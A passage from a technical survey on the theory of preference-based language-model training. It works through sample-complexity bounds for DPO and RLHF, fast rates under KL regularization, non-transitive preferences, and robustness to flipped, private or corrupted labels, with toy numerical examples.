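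A separate test of the sampler supports the theory more directly. With ordinary iterative DPO, drawing both responses from the latest policy gave a win rate of 91.2% against the starting model after three rounds and an average reward of −0.02. Drawing the second response from the starting model instead gave 89.4% and −2.63. (The printed table swaps these two rewards, judging by the text and the main results.) Sampling from the weaker starting model still let the policy learn to beat that model, but it limited further improvement. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) continues this line of work with an exploration bonus that depends on the data already collected.

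*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) questions whether optimism is necessary. It analyzes sampling from the policy that is optimal for the current estimates, with no bonus, and compares this with optimistic methods in simulations with six possible responses. In the two-response problem, however, a greedy method that starts at the reference policy still has to wait for the rare response to appear by chance, so any bound for such a method that covers this problem must grow exponentially in 1/β.

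## Getting faster rates by keeping the KL penalty in the objective

Most of the bounds so far shrink as 1/√n. But if β stays fixed and we measure success by the KL-penalized objective J_β, the same statistical error gives a bound that shrinks as 1/n.

### Suboptimality as a KL divergence

The derivation of the DPO loss wrote the objective for a prompt as β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The divergence is zero at π⋆, so for any policy π, after averaging over prompts,

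J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π⋆).

A policy is therefore within ε of the optimum exactly when its divergence from π⋆ is at most ε/β. The next step is to express this divergence in terms of the reward error.

Let e = r̂ − r⋆ be the error in the learned policy's implicit reward. The learned policy π̂ is then proportional to π⋆ · exp(e/β). Let π_s be proportional to π⋆ · exp(s · e/β), which equals π⋆ at s = 0 and π̂ at s = 1 after normalization.

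1. Define f(s) = log E_π⋆[exp(s · e/β)]. Its first derivative is the mean of e/β under π_s, and its second derivative is the variance of e/β under π_s.

2. The divergence KL(π̂ ‖ π⋆) equals f′(1) − f(1). Integrating by parts turns this into the integral of s · f″(s) from 0 to 1.

3. Multiplying by β gives

   J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_{π_s}(e) ds,

   which is at most 1/(2β) times the largest variance along the path.

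4. The variance of e under π_s is at most the mean squared error in the reward difference between a response from π_s and one from π_ref. If C_∞ is the largest probability ratio between any policy on the path and the reference policy, this is at most C_∞ · ε_stat².

Together these steps give

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ C_∞ · ε_stat² / (2β).

The error is squared in the bound because π⋆ maximizes the objective, and a smooth function is flat at its maximum. This bound uses the largest probability ratio, whereas the earlier one used the square root of an average ratio, so poor coverage weakens it more.

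In the toy case with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, β = 0.5 and an implicit reward difference of 0.8 instead of 1, the learned policy gives the better response a probability of 0.355, compared with 0.451 under π⋆. Its expected reward is 0.096 lower, but its KL penalty is also 0.086 lower, so its suboptimality is only 0.0095. The new bound on this suboptimality is 0.032, and the earlier one is 0.24. Halving the reward error cuts the suboptimality to about a quarter, 0.0024, but only halves the loss in expected reward.

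*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of analysis for preference learning. A follow-up, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), attributes the slow rate of older proofs to discarding a KL term. In the fixed-data proof given earlier, however, discarding that term only about doubles the result when errors are small, from 0.0095 to 0.019 in the toy case. The larger loss of tightness comes afterwards, when the proof bounds the errors under π⋆ and π̂ separately, although the two policies are close and their errors nearly cancel.

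### When the fast rate helps

Since ε_stat² is proportional to 1/n, the new bound is of order 1/(βn). Reaching a suboptimality of ε therefore requires on the order of 1/(βε) pairs instead of 1/ε². The two bounds below use β = 0.05 and set all other constants to one.

| Pairs n | Slow bound, 1/√n | Fast bound, 1/(βn) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
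| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

The fast bound is smaller once n exceeds 1/β², which is 400 here. Both bounds equal β at that point, so the fast rate helps only if the target suboptimality is below β.

Realistic constants greatly increase the sample size at which the bounds cross. If the slow bound is √(K/n) and the fast one is K/(βn), they cross at n = K/β². With a coverage coefficient of 10 and log(|Π|/δ) = 20, K is 200, so at β = 0.05 the crossover is 80,000 pairs. Including the squared reward-range factor from the first section, with R_max = 2, raises it to about 950 million.

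The advantage disappears as β goes to zero, because the crossover grows as 1/β². At β = 0.001, the crossover is a million pairs even with K = 1. The fast rate is also of little help in bounding unpenalized reward. To bring plain reward within ε of a comparison policy π†, a trainer can allow ε/2 for suboptimality in J_β and ε/2 for the penalty on π†. The second allowance requires β to be at most ε/(2 · KL(π† ‖ π_ref)), and substituting this β into 1/(βε) makes the requirement proportional to 1/ε² again. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) makes the same point for problems with many steps.

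A large β creates the opposite problem by leaving little to learn. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's suboptimality is at most 1/(8β), so at β = 1 it is within 0.125 of the optimum before any training.

### Reducing the coverage requirement

The bound requires coverage for every policy on the path from π⋆ to π̂. Most of this requirement disappears if the fitted reward always errs in the same direction. If it never underestimates the true reward (optimism), increasing s moves probability toward responses with larger errors, so the mean squared error is largest at π̂ and the bound depends only on the error on the learned policy's responses. If it never overestimates the true reward (pessimism), the mean squared error is largest at π⋆, so only the error on the optimal policy's responses remains in the bound.

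The optimistic version suits online learning because the trainer can collect data from the learned policy. In the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues study a contextual bandit, meaning a problem with one response per prompt, in which the learner sees a noisy numerical reward. Their method, KL-UCB, fits the rewards by least squares, adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and samples from the policy that is optimal for the result. Its regret over T rounds is of order

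(1/β) · d · log(N·T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often new responses can still surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. The theorem needs no coverage assumption about the reference policy.

The logarithm comes from adding squared uncertainties. If the reward uncertainty after t rounds is about 1/√t, the uncertainties add up to about 2√T over T rounds, but their squares add up to only about log T. With β = 0.05 and other constants set to one, both bounds on the regret are about 200 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds, the √T bound is 2,000 and the logarithmic bound is 290. The theorem covers numerical rewards, but according to the paper, known techniques extend the result to preference labels.

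With fixed data, pessimism plays the corresponding role. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) reaches a 1/ε sample complexity with coverage of only the optimal policy. It also proves that, for small ε, every method needs at least on the order of C · log N/(βε) samples on some problem, where C is the coverage coefficient of π⋆. The fast rate therefore still requires coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a 1/ε rate with the same type of coverage when the penalty is KL(π_ref ‖ π), so the fast rate is not specific to the divergence in DPO's objective.

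The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues takes a different approach, with two batches of preference pairs and no bonus. The first batch comes from the reference policy and has to be large enough to bring every reward error below β. The policy fitted to this batch then generates the second batch. By that point its probability ratios to the final policy are bounded by a constant, so the second batch doesn't need to be larger when the reference policy covers responses poorly. Up to logarithms and a factor e^(R_max), the batches need

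D²/β² and 1/(βε)

pairs. D² is the largest possible ratio between the squared reward error on one response and the mean squared error on reference responses.

With D² = 100, β = 0.05, ε = 0.001 and other factors set to one, the batches contain 40,000 and 20,000 pairs. A single batch whose size is proportional to D²/(βε) would contain two million. The method fits a separate reward model with bounded outputs, so applying the result to DPO requires a bound on V_max.

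Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for preference data. When β is below ¼ and ε is small, some problem requires on the order of min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) · log N pairs. Better algorithms can therefore improve the constants and coverage terms, but not the dependence on ε and β in the worst case.

### Greedy sampling

The October 2025 paper *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that greedy sampling, which uses the fitted rewards without any optimistic or pessimistic adjustment, achieves the fast rate if β is large enough. Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that exact DPO is the same method with a different parameterization when its policies correspond to the same class of reward functions.

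The proof relies on the KL penalty's bound on probability ratios. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this bound holds along the whole path from π⋆ to π̂, so C_∞ is at most exp(1/β). This is enough to prove logarithmic regret online and a 1/ε sample complexity with fixed data.

The cost is an exponential dependence on 1/β. For Bradley-Terry preferences and a dataset from the reference policy, the sufficient number of pairs is

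(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ) / ε.

With log(N/δ) = 20 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires about 240,000 pairs at β = 1, 3.6 million at β = 0.5 and 10²³ at β = 0.05. It can be informative only if exp(2/β) is well below n, so β must be above 2/log n, which is 0.14 for a million pairs. The threshold for β in Huang and colleagues' counterexample to DPO is also of order 1/log n.

The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with the examples in which online DPO gets stuck. The simulations used β = 1, where the online bound's exponential factor is only 2.7. In these simulations, greedy sampling performed about as well as optimistic sampling, with slightly higher cumulative regret.

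The paper also proves the first results of these orders for preferences that no reward function can represent. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each maximizes its chance of being preferred over the other, minus a KL penalty. The offline bound here has a factor of exp(8/β), so it's even more sensitive to a small β.

### Upper and lower bounds that match

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine both rates and the crossover, up to logarithms, for a finite set of prompts and responses. The learner has a fixed dataset of noisy numerical rewards. It averages the observed rewards for each response, subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of observations, and returns the policy that is optimal for the result. With S prompts, A responses per prompt and a largest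 probability ratio C between the optimal and reference policies, the suboptimality is of order

min( √(SAC/n), SAC/(βn) ).

The crossover is at n = SAC/β². For one prompt, 100 responses, C = 10 and β = 0.05, that is 400,000 observations.

Different problems are hard on each side of the crossover. With a strong penalty, π⋆ gives many responses substantial probability, so the learner has to estimate all their rewards and the errors add up. With a weak penalty, the hard problems have many equally good responses. An unpenalized learner could pick any one of them, but π⋆ spreads its probability over all of them even as β approaches zero. This keeps C small while leaving many rewards to estimate, which is why the slow rate contains a factor of A that is absent from the corresponding bound for unpenalized reward. For text, the factor of A again makes the bound's numerical values useless, so the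 result is mainly useful for understanding the shape of the curve.

Liu finds the same shape in problems with many steps. The learner knows the rewards but not how actions change the state, and it can query a simulator (a generative model) from any state and action. With N simulated transitions for each state-action pair and an effective horizon of H steps, the best achievable suboptimality is of order

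min( √(H³/N), H³/(βN) ),

up to logarithms and within a stated range of accuracies. The best previous fast-rate guarantee grew as H⁵. The improvement comes from following how estimation errors cancel along a trajectory, rather than adding the worst error at each step.

In simulations with H = 40 and four values of β, the measured suboptimality stayed within a factor of 3.6 of this formula as N ranged from 100 to 30 million. It fell as 1/√N until N reached the predicted crossover at about H³/β², and as 1/N after that. The constants in the simulations were far smaller than the ones in the theorem.

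In text generation, by contrast, the effect of adding a token is known exactly, but the reward is unknown. Liu's result therefore supports the crossover from 1/√N to 1/N as a general effect of the KL penalty, but H³ doesn't translate into a number of preference pairs for a response of H tokens.

### An exponential rate for the top-ranked response

The lower bounds concern the whole policy. Kang studies the easier question of how much reward a user loses by choosing the response that the fitted reward model ranks highest. In the toy case, fitted reward differences of 0.8 and 3 both put the right response first, so the user loses no reward with either, although neither reproduces π⋆.

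For comparisons between responses from the reference policy, Kang proves that the expected loss is at most

2 · Δ_max · M · exp(−c·n), with c = γ² / [128 · (log 2 + 2B)²].

Here Δ_max is the largest possible loss, B bounds the rewards after centering them on the reference policy's average, and M measures the size of the reward class. The key constant is γ, the smallest excess preference loss, measured with unlimited data, among reward functions in the class that pick suboptimal responses. For a fixed class, reaching an expected loss of ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

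The proof assumes that the class of reward functions is compact and that each function in it has a unique best response, ahead of all others by at least a fixed margin. A wrong ranking then lowers the reward and raises the preference loss, each by at least some fixed amount. The chance that a wrong candidate fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

The constant γ depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy samples the responses that matter. Suppose a rare response has a reference probability of 0.001, and the class contains two reward functions, one that scores it 1 higher than the common response and one that scores it 1 lower. Only about two pairs in a thousand distinguish them, so γ is about 0.0009. By the formula, shrinking the bound by a factor of e takes about a billion comparisons. A direct calculation for this example gives about 4,400,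 so the theorem is very loose here, but the true number still grows in inverse proportion to the rare response's probability.

The margin condition is also more restrictive than it looks. If one reward function can change gradually into another with a different best response, two responses must tie for best somewhere along the way, and the condition forbids ties. So a class whose parameters vary continuously without gaps can satisfy the condition only if all its reward functions agree on the best response to almost every prompt. Kang defends the margin as a difference large enough for users to notice, but two long responses that differ by one comma may have almost equal rewards.

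Kang's simulation had six responses and a true reward function with a minimum margin of 0.27, chosen by searching through random problems. Over 200 repetitions with up to 1,000 comparisons each, an exponential curve fitted the average loss better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 versus 0.66 on a logarithmic scale). The fitted class included a function that ties all six responses, so the experiment illustrates the pattern in a case the theorem doesn't cover.

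Kang also proves that greedy online learning has a bounded total loss over any number of rounds. This loss counts only the fitted model's top choices, not the responses the policy samples during training. For pairwise comparisons, the exponent in the online proof is smaller by a factor of exp(8B/β), or e¹⁶⁰ for B = 1 and β = 0.05. Using either result with a language model also requires finding the highest-reward response among all possible texts. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't do this, and reranking a few samples finds only the best of those samples.

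### Fast rates with an imperfect reward class

All these rates assume that the class contains the true reward function. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, allow its best member to be wrong by up to ζ on any prompt and response. Their optimistic method adds ζ to its uncertainty bonus and has regret of order

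(1/β) · [ d · log(N·T/δ) + T · ζ² ].

Dividing by T leaves a term of ζ²/β per round, which more data does not reduce. With ζ = 0.02 and β = 0.05, this term is 0.008, so a small misspecification adds little error. With ζ = 0.1 and β = 0.01, it is 1, the entire reward range. A first-order argument gives a better bound in that case, because a policy optimal for a reward function with errors of at most 0.1 loses at most 0.2 in J_β.

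The theorem covers numerical rewards and a known ζ. The paper suggests running the method with several candidate values when ζ is unknown, and leaves preference labels to future work.

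## Finding the errors that more data does not remove

The ζ²/β term in Hong and colleagues' bound is a floor, a part of the error that more data does not change. Floors appear when one of a theorem's assumptions fails. In preference training, this can happen because no reward function explains the preferences, the policy class can't express the right rewards, or some labels are wrong.

The excess preference loss of π̂ is the excess loss of the best policy in the class plus the further loss of π̂ relative to that policy. Only the second term shrinks as the number of preference pairs, n, grows. Suppose the excess loss is 0.182 with 1,000 pairs, 0.092 with 10,000 and 0.083 with 100,000. These values fit 0.082 + 100/n. The first tenfold increase in data roughly halves the excess loss, but the second reduces it by only about 10%.

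The held-out loss that a trainer sees levels off even without an error floor, because annotators are inconsistent. Collecting several labels for the same pair helps to separate this inconsistency from a real floor. The labels can be used to estimate the true win rate, and therefore the lowest loss that any predictor could reach.

### Preferences that no reward explains

Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, A, B and C, and annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are differences in reward, which must sum to zero around a cycle, but these log-odds sum to 2.54.

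By symmetry, the best reward function gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693 nats (the unit of a natural-log loss) per pair of different responses, while a prediction of 70% would give 0.611. The difference of 0.082 nats remains even with unlimited data and a network of any size. Annotators who flipped coins would also produce a loss of 0.693, though in that case no model could do better, so the loss alone isn't enough to detect the cycle.

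Wills and colleagues measure such violations with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Let f⋆(y,y′) be the log-odds that annotators prefer y to y′. For three responses to one prompt, define

curl(y₁,y₂,y₃) = f⋆(y₁,y₂) + f⋆(y₂,y₃) + f⋆(y₃,y₁).

The triangle-curl I is the average of curl² over prompts and triples of independent responses from the distribution that generated the training pairs. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the example, three independent responses all differ with probability 2/9, and the curl is zero when any two match, so I = 2/9 · 2.54² = 1.44.

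Their main theorem bounds the smallest excess loss that a class of reward functions can reach. Let s⋆(y) be the average log-odds of y against a random response, which is the reward function closest to the preferences in mean squared error. The smallest excess loss is at most

⅛ · (the smallest mean squared error in fitting the reward differences of s⋆) + I/24.

If all true and predicted win probabilities lie between m and 1 − m, the smallest excess loss is also at least m² · I/6. For the cycle, the upper bound is 0.060 and the lower bound is just under 0.022. The actual value is 0.055, which is two thirds of 0.082 because a third of the pairs contain the same response twice. The lower bound weakens quickly when some preferences are nearly unanimous, because m is then close to zero.

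Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, the ordering is consistent, but the model would require A to beat C 84% of the time. The best reward fit predicts 64% for the two neighboring pairs and 76% for A against C, and leaves a floor of 0.008 nats, a tenth of the floor for the cycle.

A larger network reduces only the first term of the upper bound. For ReLU networks, Wills and colleagues show that this term shrinks as the product of depth and width grows, at a rate that depends on the input dimension. With 100 input dimensions and a smoothness exponent of 1, the best case they allow, the product must be about 34 million times as large to halve the term. More capacity can therefore remove this error in principle, but the theorem would be a poor guide to choosing a network.

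With n pairs and scores clipped to ±B, the excess loss of the fitted policy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(capacity term) + I/24 + 8 · ℜ_n + 2 · log(1 + e^(2B)) · √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where ℜ_n measures how well the class can fit random labels. For B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the last term drops below the cycle's 0.060 at about 33,000 pairs. It falls as 1/√n, whereas the excess loss typically falls as 1/n when the class contains the truth.

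### What a floor in the loss means for the policy

A floor in the loss does not always harm the policy. In the cycle, the best fit has an implicit reward of zero for every response, so DPO returns the reference policy, which gives each response a probability of one third. No other policy beats this one more than half the time, so it is the minimax winner despite the floor of 0.082 nats.

The best fit to the cycle is poor at predicting which response annotators prefer, even though Wills and colleagues prove that a small excess loss guarantees nearly the best possible accuracy. The fit predicts a tie for every pair and scores 50%, while ranking A over B over C would score 57%, because that order agrees with two of the three majority preferences.

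The three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, described earlier, has the opposite pattern. Nearly all the data compare one pair of responses, and the policy class can match the reward gap between them, so the excess loss is close to zero. DPO still makes the policy worse than the reference, and this error comes from the policy class rather than the annotators.

Gopalan and colleagues describe this error as a projection. With unlimited data, DPO selects the implicit reward function in its class that minimizes

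Σ (number of comparisons of the pair) · KL(true win probability ‖ predicted win probability).

If the class contains the true reward, the minimum is zero, and the weights don't matter as long as the compared pairs determine the reward. If the class doesn't contain the true reward, the result depends on which pairs are weighted most heavily in the dataset.

They also use the example to argue that all-policy coverage is not sufficient for DPO. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so no policy can have a probability ratio above 3, but DPO still fails. But the pairs in the example don't come from the reference policy, which would produce all three comparisons equally often. If they did, DPO's implicit reward for the first response would be −0.43, close to the −0.50 of the best policy in the class at large β. A squared loss on the true reward gaps would give exactly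 −0.50. In general, when β is large, least squares on pairs from the reference policy finds the best policy in a misspecified class. DPO's failure at large β therefore comes from the choice of pairs and, to a lesser extent, from the curvature of the logistic loss.

### AuxDPO

The remedy from Gopalan and colleagues starts from the policy that two-stage RLHF would find with an accurate reward model. When β is large, that policy is one natural-gradient step from the reference policy. A natural-gradient step is a gradient step scaled by how strongly each weight changes the output distribution. Many reward functions lead to the same step. In the three-response example, the step depends only on the reward gap between the first two responses, so adding the same amount to both rewards does not change it.

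AuxDPO adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset and restricts these numbers to directions that leave the step unchanged. In the example, the first two responses must get the same adjustment. The adjustment can then account for their advantage over the third response, while the policy has to account for the gap between the first two. With unlimited data that include all three comparisons, in any proportions, the policy is correct.

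In the AuxDPO experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% and 32.6% with two other DPO variants, and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

These gains are large, but they don't show that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. A language model usually has far more weights than the dataset has responses, so the responses' gradients are typically linearly independent. An exact restriction would then force every adjustment to zero and turn AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation instead uses a penalty, which allows nonzero adjustments. Those adjustments might help in another way, for example by absorbing unusual labels.

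### When DPO and two-stage RLHF give the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and RLHF return the same policy when the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as DPO's implicit reward. Both methods then maximize the same likelihood over the same functions, so they select the same reward. The best policy for that reward is the DPO policy, so RLHF's reinforcement learning stage returns it too. The result assumes exact optimization and a policy class that contains the maximizers, but it holds for any dataset, even one that is small or has poor coverage.

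Any theoretical advantage of either method must therefore come from a difference between the classes or from imperfect training. The coverage-based separation described earlier, for instance, relies on bounding the reward model's outputs but not DPO's implicit reward. The failure in Gopalan and colleagues' example also requires unequal classes, because a reward model with the same single adjustable number would lead RLHF to the same bad policy.

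*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the cases with unlimited data, using the KL-penalized objective J_β.

| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains π⋆ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find π⋆ |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds π⋆; RLHF can do worse |
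| No | No, and the classes match | The methods tie; online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one class contains the other | Either method can win |

Online DPO can't always close the gap in the second row. Shi and colleagues give an example where it does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampler designed to bring its gradient close to that of J_β. Online DPO can help in the fourth row because new pairs change which errors the projection emphasizes. Shi and colleagues conclude that the comparison depends on the quality of the two reward functions, which they measure by the mean squared error in reward differences on responses from the policy that each function produces. This error is ε_stat² with the learned policy's distribution in place of the training distribution.

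### Dimension, sample size and β

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the methods with finite data. They assume rewards linear in d_R features and policies log-linear in d_P features. Leaving out coverage factors and the cost of the KL penalty, the bounds on suboptimality are of order

√(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

With 4,096 features in each class, β = 0.1 and the other constants set to one, RLHF has the smaller bound at 20,000 pairs (0.45, against 2.0 for DPO), while DPO has the smaller bound at a million pairs (0.041, against 0.064 for RLHF). Nika and colleagues infer that RLHF is better for small samples and DPO for large ones.

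The equivalence theorem casts doubt on that inference. If the two sets of features are the same and no limit on the parameters binds, both methods return the same policy, so both bounds apply to both methods. The bounds then differ because the DPO proof uses the curvature of the KL-penalized objective, which gives the fast rate from the previous section, and the RLHF proof doesn't.

Their conclusion about dimension still holds despite this objection because it concerns reward and policy classes of different dimensions. With the best choice of β, DPO's bound becomes √(d_P/n). If a reward with 100 features requires a policy with 10,000, the bounds for a million pairs are 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO.

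Nika and colleagues also study rewards outside the linear class. If the best linear reward is off by at most ε_app, RLHF's bound gains a term of 2ε_app that more data does not remove. DPO's bound gains the smaller of 2ε_app and a multiple of β · KL(π_θ⋆ ‖ π⋆), where π_θ⋆ is the best log-linear policy. They argue that DPO can remove this extra term by shrinking β as 1/√n, provided the divergence stays bounded.

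That condition matters most. By the identity in the previous section, π_θ⋆ falls short of π⋆ in J_β by exactly β · KL(π_θ⋆ ‖ π⋆), and a smaller β does not generally remove this shortfall. Suppose three responses have weights e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and the third response has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. No value of θ gives the third response a probability above one third. When β falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the divergence rises from 5.6 to 66 and the shortfall rises from 0.56 to 0.66.

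Nika and colleagues also state that the policy class contains a regularized optimum in this setting. Taken literally, this makes the divergence zero, and the result agrees with the third row of the table. DPO avoids the reward model's error if its policy class contains such an optimum.

### Sparse rewards

A reward can be easier to learn than the policy it implies, even when the reward class and the policy class both contain the right answer and have the same number of parameters. Shi and colleagues prove this for two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features and the reward for the second depends on one.

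A reward model can score the first token with k nonzero weights. A policy can't, because the best probability for the first token also depends on how good the continuations are likely to be. DPO therefore has to learn

(sparse reward of the first token) + log of the average, over second tokens from π_ref, of exp(reward of the second token/β).

The second term can involve all d features. Up to logarithmic factors, the estimation error is at most √(k · log(d)/n) for the reward model with a standard sparsity penalty, and at least of order d/n for DPO. With k = 5, d = 4,096, n = 20,000 and constants set to one, these bounds are 0.05 and 0.20. An estimator that is harder to compute reduces the reward model's error to k · log(d)/n, or 0.002.

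The theorem assumes that both methods have the correct weights for the second token, and the reward model needs an estimator that exploits sparsity, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do explicitly. With the standard penalty, the bounds also stop showing an advantage at about 400,000 pairs, because d/n falls faster than 1/√n. In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

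### Why online training can help without new labels

In their online training experiments, Swamy and colleagues collect no new human judgments. They train a reward model on the same preference pairs as DPO, use it to rank 25 new responses per prompt from the policy, and make the highest- and lowest-ranked responses a new training pair. This procedure can't add information about the annotators, because everything the reward model contains about them came from the original dataset.

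It still helps. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models on TL;DR summarization, used the DPO loss throughout, and started the reward model from the same checkpoint as the policy. GPT-4o compared the summaries with human-written ones. The win rates over three seeds, from the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, were:

| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
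| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The proposed explanation is a generation-verification gap, which means that judging a summary takes a simpler function than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data. Training the reward model therefore produces a simple reward, and reinforcement learning then searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies. The reward and policy classes are equivalent in theory, but training effectively explores a smaller part of the reward class. This explanation assumes that the true reward is simple, which is information the preference labels don't provide.

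This account agrees with the sparse-reward theorem and with Nika and colleagues' result for when d_R is much smaller than d_P. It is also compatible with the equivalence theorem, which assumes that both methods find the exact maximum-likelihood solution over the full class.

Swamy and colleagues tested it by removing the gap between writing and judging in two ways. The first test used two-word summaries, which are hardly more complex to write than to judge, and online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. The second used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures word overlap with a reference summary that the model couldn't see. Judging well then requires knowing the reference, which would also make writing easy. Online DPO scored 0.352, slightly below DPO's 0.354.

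The two-word test is weaker evidence than the ROUGE-L result. A reference policy covers two-word responses far better than full summaries, so an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. Coverage explains the ROUGE-L result less well, because the summaries there were not limited to two words. In a separate check, reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that the reward for this task is simple.

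### Random flips and private labels

Suppose each label has a probability q of being reversed, independently of everything else. A response with true win probability p then wins with probability

(1 − 2q) · p + q.

If the trainer ignores flipped labels, they create an error floor that more data does not remove. With a flip probability of q = 0.1, a true reward gap of 2 looks like 1.42, and a gap of 4 looks like 2.05. The responses stay in the same order, but the apparent gaps no longer add up. Two gaps of 2 should sum to the gap of 4, but their apparent values sum to 2.83 (before rounding) instead of 2.05. Flipped labels therefore have a nonzero triangle-curl even when the true preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

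If the trainer knows q, the floor disappears and the flips only cost data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss on each pair with

[ (1 − q) · L(observed order) − q · L(reversed order) ] / (1 − 2q),

where L is the DPO loss. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label. For log-linear policies with d parameters and good coverage of the features, suboptimality is of order

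(1/(1 − 2q)) · √(d/n).

The required number of pairs therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)², which is 1.6 at q = 0.1, 4 at q = 0.25 and 25 at q = 0.4. Nobody knows the flip rate of human annotators, so Chowdhury and colleagues tune q by cross-validation. If q is wrong, part of the error floor remains. In their experiments on movie-review sentiment and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, DPO's performance fell at high noise levels and the corrected method was less affected.

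On a finite dataset, training a flexible model with the corrected loss favors extreme reward differences even more strongly than DPO does. DPO's loss on a single pair falls toward zero as the implicit reward difference grows, but the corrected loss falls without limit because it subtracts a multiple of the loss on the reversed order. A limit like V_max is therefore more important with the corrected loss.

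The alternative is to include the flips in the likelihood by minimizing −log[(1 − 2q) · p̂ + q] for the observed order. This loss can't exceed −log q. A loss can have the right minimizer even if its average differs from the clean loss, though Chowdhury and colleagues rejected this one as biased because of that difference. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026; first appeared in December 2025) proves that a version of χPO with this likelihood has the same factor of 1/(1 − 2q) in its error bound, and that no method can improve on the factor.

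Privacy is the case where q really is known. Under local differential privacy, a random mechanism flips each annotator's label before the trainer receives it, so that no one can be sure what the annotator chose. With privacy parameter s, the flip probability is 1/(1 + e^s), and smaller values of s give stronger privacy. The cost factor becomes

c = 1/(1 − 2q) = (e^s + 1)/(e^s − 1).

For s = 1, 27% of labels flip and training needs 4.7 times as many pairs. For s = 0.1, it needs about 400 times as many.

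### Corrupted labels

An adversary or a systematic recording error can leave some error that no correction removes. In the standard model from robust statistics, each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary unknown distribution. Suppose α = 0.05 and one response wins 52.5% of a very large number of comparisons. Its true win rate could be 50%, if every bad label favors it, or 55.3%, if every bad label goes against it. Both cases produce the same data, but the reward gap is 0 in the first and 0.21 in the second.

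*SquareχPO* (2025) introduced a method for labels that are both private and corrupted. It keeps χPO's penalty and clipping but replaces the log loss with

( 2p̂ − 1 − c · z )²,

where z is +1 if the first response won and −1 otherwise. With random flips alone, the average of c · z is 2p − 1, so the squared loss has the right minimum. The loss is also bounded, which limits how far a bad label can move the fit. The method doesn't need to know α.

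Weng and colleagues prove a better guarantee for the same algorithm. Suboptimality is of order K · (c · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + floor), where K = e^(2R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √C^π†. The only coverage K depends on is the comparison policy's. The floor depends on whether corruption happens before or after the privacy mechanism. The last column uses α = 0.01 and s = 1.

| Order of events | Earlier floor | New floor | Example |
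|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, then privacy | √α | α | 0.10 → 0.010 |
| Privacy, then corruption | √(c · α) | c · α | 0.15 → 0.022 |

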